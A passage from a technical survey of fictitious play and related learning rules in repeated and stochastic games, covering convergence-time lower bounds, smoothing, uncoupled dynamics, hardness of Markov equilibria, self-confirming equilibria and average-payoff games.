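From every nonzero cell except the 11, exactly one player can gain by switching, and the gain is always 1. If the players start in the lower left corner and keep their current actions when indifferent, they pass through every nonzero cell in order:

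| Rounds | Row | Column | Payoff | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4–10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 11–38 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| 39–179 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 141 |
| 180–1,025 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 846 |
| 1,026–6,948 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5,923 |
| 6,949–54,332 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 47,384 |
| 54,333–480,789 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 426,457 |
| 480,790–4,745,359 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4,264,570 |
| From 4,745,360 | 3 | 4 | 11 | No end |

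The better action would have earned nothing against the opponent's play before the current cell, and it now earns only 1 more per round than the current action. It has to make up the current action's entire past total before the player switches, so the players stay in a cell with payoff v about v times as long as in the previous one.

For an n×n game of this kind, Panageas and colleagues prove that reaching an ε-equilibrium from the corner takes at least on the order of

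4ⁿ ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ + 1/(n√ε)

rounds, however the players break ties. The first term does not depend on the accuracy ε. If the players start in a random cell, the bound on the expected time is smaller by a factor of n².

The same bound applies to identical-interest stochastic games, since these include games with one state. With one state, Baudin and Laraki's rule reduces to ordinary fictitious play, so neither γ nor the speed of the payoff estimates can shorten the delay. Their convergence theorem therefore cannot hold with a rate polynomial in the number of actions. Payoffs need not be low during this delay. In the example, the players receive 10 in about 90 percent of the rounds before they reach the equilibrium.

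Convergence can take even longer with more players. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) construct a potential game with n players who have two actions each. Fictitious play needs at least 2^(C·2ⁿ) rounds to come within 1/2ⁿ of an equilibrium in this game, for some constant C > 0.

They also show that smoothing does not remove the problem if it fades over time. Their players smooth total past payoffs with a learning rate of t^(−a), where 0 ≤ a < 1. This is the same as smoothing average payoffs with a temperature of t^(a−1), which tends to zero. In two-player games with m actions each, the players can still need a number of rounds exponential in m log m to reach an accuracy only polynomial in 1/m. The result does not cover a fixed temperature, which Baudin and Laraki use in their smooth rule.

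### Choosing the step size

Ordinary fictitious play moves the averages a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way toward the latest best replies. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the fraction η that makes V smallest after the move. As long as the best replies stay the same, each move multiplies V by 1 − η. When a player is indifferent between actions, the best fraction may be zero, which would stop the process, so they require η to be at least some small δ. They call this method almost greedy fictitious play.

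Markakis and Santorinaios prove that the gap is of order 1/(κT) after T rounds, until it reaches about √(δ/κ). Here κ is a constant that depends on the game, and the proof requires the best action's lead over the other actions to be at least κ times V throughout the process. But near beliefs that make a player indifferent, the lead approaches zero while V may not, so in general no positive κ works for all beliefs. Markakis and Santorinaios could not bound κ, and their experiments are better evidence of the method's speed than the theorem is.

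In random games with 50 and 500 actions per player, V fell roughly like n/T, where n is the number of actions. Each round takes longer than in ordinary fictitious play because the method has to search for η, but the total time can be much shorter. Ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds to reach a gap of 0.0001 in a 50×50 game, while the new method took just over 4.

The drawbacks are that the averages are no longer the frequencies of past actions and that both players must use the same η. The method is therefore a way to compute an equilibrium rather than a description of how people learn. It applies to games with a single state, so the bound has no discount factor, and it uses exact, unsmoothed best replies.

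### Seeing the opponent's last strategy

*Provably Efficient Fictitious Play Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) obtains a rate for games with several states by restricting the transitions. Either one player controls the transitions, or each player controls a separate part of the state and looks only at that part when choosing an action. The players play K episodes of H steps each without knowing the payoffs or transitions in advance.

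Before each episode, a player sees the complete strategy the opponent used in the last one. The player multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of a small constant times that action's estimated payoff against that strategy. These factors accumulate over episodes, so the probabilities depend on total past payoffs, as in smoothed fictitious play. The estimates are optimistic, with a bonus for actions the players have rarely tried. A player who does not control the transitions also weights payoffs by how likely the controller is to reach each state.

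Qiu and colleagues measure a player's regret, the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned over all K episodes and what the player's strategies earned. With a single controller, each player's regret is at most of order

|S|H²√(|A¹|K) + H√(|S||A¹||A²|K),

apart from logarithmic factors, where player 1 is the controller. The average regret per episode thus falls like 1/√K, and an accuracy of ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes. There is no discount factor, but H plays a similar role to 1/(1 − γ). The smoothing leaves no permanent error, because the constant in the exponential becomes smaller as the planned number of episodes increases.

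The regret bound holds even against an opponent who does not follow the rule. If both players follow it, each can pick one of their K strategies at random and use it for a whole episode, which gives an approximate equilibrium. However, observing an opponent's complete strategy is a much stronger requirement than observing their actions.

### Learning from payoffs alone

Chen and colleagues give bounds for discounted zero-sum games in which both players influence the transitions and see only the state and their own payoffs. As in the actor-dual-critic rule, players draw actions from their average strategies, which change more slowly than their estimates of each action's value. But here players smooth their best replies with temperature τ, and the ratio of the two step sizes is a constant c.

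The main change is that the players hold the state values fixed for N steps, update them all at once, and repeat this M times, instead of changing them ever more slowly. The auxiliary games stay the same during the N steps, which makes it possible to bound how well the players learn them. The proof also tracks the disagreement between the players' state values directly, which gives the rate that the earlier Lyapunov function could not.

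If η is the step size for the payoff estimates, the expected gap is at most the sum of four terms. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states and actions, they are:

| Cause of the error | Size |
|---|---|
| Too few updates of the state values | M((1 + γ)/2)^(M−1) / (τ(1 − γ)³) |
| Too few steps between updates | √N (1 − cη/2)^(N/2) / (τ(1 − γ)⁵) |
| Random actions and transitions | √η / (c(1 − γ)⁵) |
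| Smoothing | τ/(1 − γ)² |

For a fixed temperature, the players need about 1/ε² steps to reduce the first three terms to ε, or 1/ε in a game with one state. The last term remains, and with γ = 0.8 it is 25τ, ignoring the omitted factors.

Lowering τ is extremely expensive in this bound, because it leaves very little exploration. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, can guarantee only that a player with m actions takes each one with probability at least

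1 / [1 + (m − 1) exp(2/((1 − γ)τ))],

and c has to be even smaller than this. For two actions and γ = 0.8, a smoothing error of 0.1 requires τ to be about 0.006 if the constant in the bound is 1. The guaranteed probability is then about 10⁻⁷⁵³. The number of steps in the bound therefore grows exponentially with 1/ε if the goal is an exact equilibrium of the original game.

The 2024 paper solves this problem by mixing a small amount of uniformly random play into the smoothed best reply. The guaranteed minimum probability of each action then falls only in proportion to the amount of random play, and about ε⁻⁸ steps are enough, whether the game has one state or several.

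The exponent is easiest to explain for one state. If the amount of random play is τ, the main errors are of order τ, √η/τ^(3/2) and c/τ². To bring all three down to ε, τ must be of order ε, η of order ε⁵ and c of order ε³. The step size for strategies, cη, is then of order ε⁸, so the players need roughly 1/ε⁸ steps, and halving the error takes about 256 times as many.

These are upper bounds, and actual learning may be much faster. But Chen and colleagues cite results for one-state games in which players with the same information need only about ε⁻⁴ steps. Those players use mirror descent, which gradually shifts strategies toward higher payoffs instead of toward a best reply.

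## General-sum games, average payoffs and other limits

An extension of fictitious play that reduces to the ordinary rule when there is only one state cannot converge in every stochastic game, because it follows Shapley's cycle in his one-state 3×3 game, whatever the discount factor and however slowly the players update their payoff estimates. Beliefs can also cycle when there are more states. If the players face the 3×3 game in every state and their actions do not affect the transitions, continuation payoffs do not affect their choices, and beliefs can cycle in every state that the players keep visiting.

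Some other gaps in the theory are only missing proofs. For example, it is not known whether private best-reply estimates converge in common-payoff games where several players influence the transitions.

### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Shapley's cycle might seem to be the fault of best replies, so that a cleverer way of adjusting would avoid it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, trace the difficulty to missing information instead. A rule is uncoupled if no player uses the other players' payoffs. Their theorem is about one-shot games and covers uncoupled rules of the form

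ẋⁱ = Fⁱ(x; uⁱ),

where x lists all players' current mixed actions and uⁱ is player i's payoff function. The rule is deterministic, runs in continuous time, depends on the past only through x, and has a continuously differentiable F. Hart and Mas-Colell consider families of games that each have exactly one Nash equilibrium. They call a rule Nash-convergent if it leads to that equilibrium from every starting point and if, close to the equilibrium, all eigenvalues of the matrix of F's derivatives have negative real parts, so that small errors die out exponentially. The theorem states that there are games for which no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent throughout a family containing all games with nearly the same payoffs.

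One proof uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player has two actions and wants to differ from the next player, with player 1 coming after player 3. Player i receives aⁱ for playing the first action when the next player plays the second, 1 for playing the second when the next player plays the first, and 0 if their actions match. In equilibrium, the next player plays the first action with probability aⁱ/(1 + aⁱ), which makes player i indifferent between the two actions. If every aⁱ is 1, all three players choose each action with probability 1/2.

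Raising a³ to 1.1 increases player 1's equilibrium probability to about 0.524, while the other two players still mix evenly. A Nash-convergent rule has to stay at this new equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, so under an uncoupled rule player 1 must also stay at 0.524 in the original game when the others mix evenly. The same holds for every other probability near one half. Close to the original equilibrium, player 1's rate of change therefore does not depend on player 1's own probability, and the same argument applies to players 2 and 3. All diagonal entries of the derivative matrix are then zero. Their sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts.

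The theorem covers smooth fictitious play with a fixed temperature. In the modified game, player 1 is indifferent when player 2 mixes evenly, so the smooth rule pulls player 1 back to one half, although equilibrium requires 0.524. The theorem does not cover ordinary fictitious play, because best replies change discontinuously, but Shapley's example already shows that ordinary fictitious play can fail to converge. Rules with separate payoff estimates are also formally excluded, since the estimates are additional variables. Sayin and colleagues cite the theorem as ruling out convergence for any uncoupled rule, which is more than it proves.

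According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), an earlier rule with auxiliary variables overcame the obstacle in the same game while remaining uncoupled. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that versions of the replicator dynamics, in which players shift toward actions that do better than average, can also reach mixed equilibria when they include such variables.

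The theorem does not contradict the convergence results for two-player zero-sum and potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that in those classes, one player's payoff function determines what matters about the other's. Restricting the game to such a class therefore gives players information about each other's payoffs that they would otherwise lack under an uncoupled rule.

Random moves and memory also help players reach an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, study one-shot games played repeatedly. No uncoupled, time-independent rule based only on the last round reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, but a rule based on the last two rounds can. Under this rule, each player repeats their last action if no player's action changed between the last two rounds and their own was a best reply. Otherwise, they choose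 uniformly at random. Play eventually hits a pure equilibrium twice in a row and then stays there.

This blind search can take a very long time. With ten players, three actions each and a single pure equilibrium, a random draw has a 1 in 59,049 chance of hitting the equilibrium, so hitting it twice in a row takes about 3.5 billion rounds on average. For games with only mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell use the same idea with longer memory. The players repeat a whole block of actions if its frequencies form an approximate equilibrium, and otherwise keep searching.

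### Equilibria that are hard to compute

Players who know everyone's payoffs face a computational obstacle. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general-sum discounted games, even with two players and γ = 1/2, so an efficient algorithm probably does not exist.

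The result comes in two forms. If no player may gain much by deviating, whatever the starting state, the problem is hard for some fixed level of accuracy. If this limit on gains applies only on average over a given distribution of starting states, the proof requires the permitted gain to shrink in proportion to 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. Hardness at a fixed accuracy in this second case depends on an unproved conjecture.

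In the games that Daskalakis and colleagues construct, only one player's action matters in each state. A mediator therefore gains nothing by correlating the players' actions, and a coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. The games imitate circuits, and the probability of an action in a state represents the value on a wire. In a simplified gate, player 1 chooses in state v between a certain payoff of 1/2 in the next step and a move to state u, where player 1 receives 1 if player 2 chooses "yes" and nothing if player 2 chooses "no". Ignoring later payoffs, player 1 takes the certain payoff if the probability of "yes" is below one half and moves to u if it is above. The choice in v thus inverts the signal in u. Because these circuits can contain loops, the values cannot be computed one after another, and it is hard to find values that satisfy all gates at once.

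As in the single-controller case, a learning rule is therefore unlikely to reach a stationary equilibrium quickly in every game, though it might do so slowly. This obstacle is separate from uncoupledness because it remains even if the players share all their information. It does not rule out fast convergence in particular classes of games, and it does not apply to equilibria whose strategies change over time.

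### States that play stops visiting

Convergence proofs for rules that describe actual play assume that play keeps returning to every state. The following common-payoff game, with γ = 0.9, shows what can happen when it doesn't.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Payoff to each player | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Player 1 | Stay | 1 | X |
| X | Player 1 | Go | 0 | Y |
| Y | Player 2 | Left | 4 | X |
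| Y | Player 2 | Right | 0 | X |

Player 2 would always choose left in Y, so player 1 should go whenever play is in X, which is worth about 18.9. But suppose player 1 starts out believing that player 2 chooses left with probability 0.3, and has payoff estimates that are correct for this belief and for a policy of staying in X. Staying is then worth 10. Y appears to be worth 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 9 = 10.2, so going appears to be worth only 0.9 × 10.2 = 9.18. Player 1 therefore stays, play never reaches Y, and no later update changes the belief or the estimates. With a belief step of one half, a single visit to Y would raise the belief to 0.65 and the estimated payoff from going to 10.44, above the 10 from staying.

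Drew Fudenberg and David Levine call such an outcome a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best reply to beliefs that are correct about everything the players observe, but may be wrong about situations that never arise. In this game, staying forever is also the outcome of a Nash equilibrium for play that starts in X, in which player 2 would choose right in Y. That choice does not lower player 2's payoff as long as play never reaches Y, but these strategies are not an equilibrium for play that starts in Y. With three or more players, two of them can hold different wrong beliefs about a third, and the outcome need not match that of any Nash equilibrium.

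Daskalakis and colleagues note a similar limit for players who repeatedly restart from a random state. If some states are too hard to reach from the starting states, nobody can learn an equilibrium that holds from every state, so their learning result uses a weaker condition that averages over starting states.

In a two-player zero-sum game, optimistic starting estimates prevent this kind of pessimism. A player always expects a best reply to earn at least the minimax value of the auxiliary game, whatever they believe about the opponent. If all of a player's Q-estimates start at or above their true values, every update keeps them there, so the player never underrates a state. Optimistic estimates give no such protection in the common-payoff game above, because the pessimism comes from the belief about player 2 and not from the payoff estimates. Occasional random actions would correct it, but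 then players reach only an approximate equilibrium.

### Very patient players and average payoffs

The proofs for discounted games become weaker as γ approaches 1. The Shapley operator shrinks differences between payoff estimates by a factor of γ. The proof for private estimates also needs a constant λ between 1 and 1/γ, an interval whose width shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Renault (2019) explains in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that without discounting, the operator never moves two sets of estimates further apart, but it may not bring them closer. For example, if a game has one state and always pays 1, the operator adds 1 to any estimate and so has no fixed point.

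One remedy is to multiply total payoffs by 1 − γ, which expresses them per step. In finite zero-sum games, these values converge as γ approaches 1. The strategies that attain them can be useless in the limit, however, as an example from Renault's tutorial shows. Two players each choose a first or a second action. If both choose the first, player 1 receives nothing and they play again. If their choices differ, player 1 receives 1 in that step and forever after. If both choose the second, player 1 receives nothing from then on. Both players choose the second action with the same equilibrium probability:

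| Discount factor γ | Value per step | Probability of the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

The value tends to 1, but the strategies tend toward both players always choosing the first action, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0. Player 1 could get close to 1 per step by choosing the second action with a small fixed probability.

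In a game called the Big Match, player 1 has no stationary strategy that is even approximately optimal for average payoffs. In each step, player 1 waits or stops, and player 2 chooses left or right. While waiting, player 1 receives 1 for each right and nothing for each left. If player 2 chooses left when player 1 stops, player 1 receives 1 in every step from then on, and otherwise nothing. With discounting, the value is 1/2 per step for every γ, and player 1's optimal probability of stopping is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), or about 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

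With average payoffs, player 2 can defeat any fixed probability of stopping. If the probability is positive, player 2 always chooses right, and player 1 eventually stops at the wrong moment. If the probability is zero, player 2 always chooses left. Renault adds that even if player 1 varies the probability over time, no strategy that ignores past actions guarantees a positive amount in all sufficiently long games.

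Blackwell and Ferguson found a strategy in 1968 that does use past actions. If player 2 has chosen right m times more often than left, player 1 stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)²,

where M is a fixed whole number. With M = 9, this is 1/100 at the start, 1/25 when left is ahead by five, and 1/400 when right is ahead by ten. Player 1 thus takes the risk of stopping mostly when player 2 has been choosing left. A large enough M guarantees nearly 1/2 per step in every sufficiently long game. Fictitious play cannot learn such a strategy as a stationary equilibrium, because beliefs record only one frequency per action in each state.

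Leslie and colleagues have a convergence result for the limit of patient players. In their third process, the players' mixed strategies change fastest, the payoff estimates change more slowly, and the discount factor rises toward 1 slowest of all. The payoff estimates then converge to the limit of the discounted values. The discount factor has to change slowest because, as it rises, the values move and the contraction that pulls the estimates toward them weakens. This process finds the right value, but not necessarily a good way to play for average payoffs. In the example with the table, the strategies would again approach always choosing the first action.

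These difficulties arise when a single action can have permanent consequences. If play returns to every state whatever the players do, a zero-sum game with average payoffs has optimal stationary strategies to which fictitious play could converge. Play also always returns to both states in the two-state counterexample of Schoenmakers and colleagues, but that game is not zero-sum.

### Opponents who predict the next action

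All the convergence theorems also assume that the other players follow a suitable learning rule. Suppose that player 1 uses fictitious play in matching pennies and wants to match, but player 2 knows the rule and can predict player 1's moves. Player 1 again starts out believing that player 2 plays heads with probability 0.7.

| Round | Player 1's belief in heads | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1's payoff |
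|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 2 | 0.350 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 3 | 0.567 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 4 | 0.425 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 5 | 0.540 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 6 | 0.450 | tails | heads | −1 |

Player 1 loses every round, although the belief converges to the equilibrium probability of one half. Always playing heads would have broken even.

In a one-state game, fictitious play does badly only if the player often has a reason to switch actions. The measure is the gap between the player's total payoff and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. The gap does not change in a round that leaves the player's action a best reply, and it grows only in rounds that give the player a reason to switch. The predicting opponent causes a switch after every round, so the gap grows steadily. In Shapley's cycle, the runs of repeated actions lengthen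 so quickly that the average gap per round tends to zero, even though beliefs never converge.

Fictitious play does well against an opponent whose strategy converges. If player 2 independently chooses heads 60 percent of the time, player 1's belief approaches 0.6, so player 1 eventually always plays heads and earns 0.2 per round on average, the most anyone could earn against this opponent. The rule of Sayin and colleagues has the same property in stochastic games, provided that play keeps visiting the states in question. The opponent's strategy itself must converge, because convergence of the opponent's frequencies is not enough, as the table shows.

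Smoothing greatly reduces player 1's losses. Suppose player 2 continues the sequence above and player 1 uses the logit rule with τ = 0.1. By about the hundredth round, player 1 chooses the more likely action with probability about 0.52 or 0.53, and loses about 0.05 per round on average instead of 1.

Similar protection is harder to get in stochastic games, where an opponent's strategy also affects which states a player reaches. Farina and colleagues cite several results showing that learning to do as well as the best fixed strategy is computationally intractable in various Markov games. They leave open whether an efficient rule that plays stationary strategies can match the best stationary strategy in discounted general-sum games.

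### Easier equilibria to reach

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a more realistic goal, and it can also give players higher payoffs. In Shapley's game, a mediator could choose one of the six cells of the cycle at random and tell each player which action to take. Each player would then average 1/2. A player who ignored the mediator and chose any fixed action would average 1/3, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

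With several states, finding such an equilibrium becomes tractable if the mediator's recommendations may depend on the step as well as the state. If the players know the game, they can again work backward from a distant final step, this time using linear programming to solve each state's auxiliary game. With γ = 0.9 and payoffs measured per step, about 46 steps are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

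Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm for players who do not know the game. For each state and step, every player runs a standard method for choosing among actions based only on that player's own payoffs. The players save strategies that reach new states, so that they can return there, and treat insufficiently explored states as if they paid the maximum. The number of episodes needed is at most of order

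|S|³ m / [(1 − γ)¹⁰ ε³],

apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the largest number of actions any player has and ε is the accuracy. The number of action profiles does not enter the bound, but for γ = 0.9, the discount factor alone contributes a factor of ten billion. The players also need a shared source of random numbers.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes another family of algorithms, including V-learning, whose resource requirements also grow with the number of actions available to the player who has the most. The strategies these algorithms recommend depend on the history of play.

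A different approach is to change what players want. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, study players who are averse to risk and choose imperfectly. Given payoffs Qⁱ and the opponent's mixed action π⁻ⁱ, player i chooses the mixed action y that maximizes

min over p of [ Σ y(aⁱ) p(a⁻ⁱ) Qⁱ(aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ) + D(p, π⁻ⁱ) ] − εν(y).

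The player prepares for the worst mixed action p the opponent might use, but the penalty D makes the player less concerned about actions far from π⁻ⁱ. The last term rewards randomness. When neither player can improve its objective, their strategies form a risk-averse quantal-response equilibrium.

If the objectives are curved strongly enough, this equilibrium is unique and changes gradually with the payoffs. In ordinary general-sum games, by contrast, a tiny change in continuation payoffs can make an equilibrium disappear. Zhang and Mazumdar use this to construct a contraction like Shapley's, and so a form of Q-learning that converges for two players whatever their stage payoffs. Their argument requires

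γ < μ / [ μ + 2L(√|A¹| + √|A²|) ],

where μ measures the curvature and L limits how fast D can change. The paper also allows equality, but the contraction argument then fails.

The theorem's conditions on D conflict and need repair. D must be a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, but the required curvature makes the midpoint between two mixed actions less than half the full distance from each. The path through the midpoint would then be shorter than the direct path, which violates the triangle inequality. The proof seems to need only that D changes by at most L times any change in the opponent's mixed action, and a squared distance meets this condition.

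Even with this repair, the players must be very impatient. If D is never negative and equals zero when p = π⁻ⁱ, μ can be at most √2 L. With two actions per player, γ must then be below 0.2, and the limit is lower with more actions. Each update also requires solving auxiliary games that use both players' payoffs, so the method is not uncoupled.
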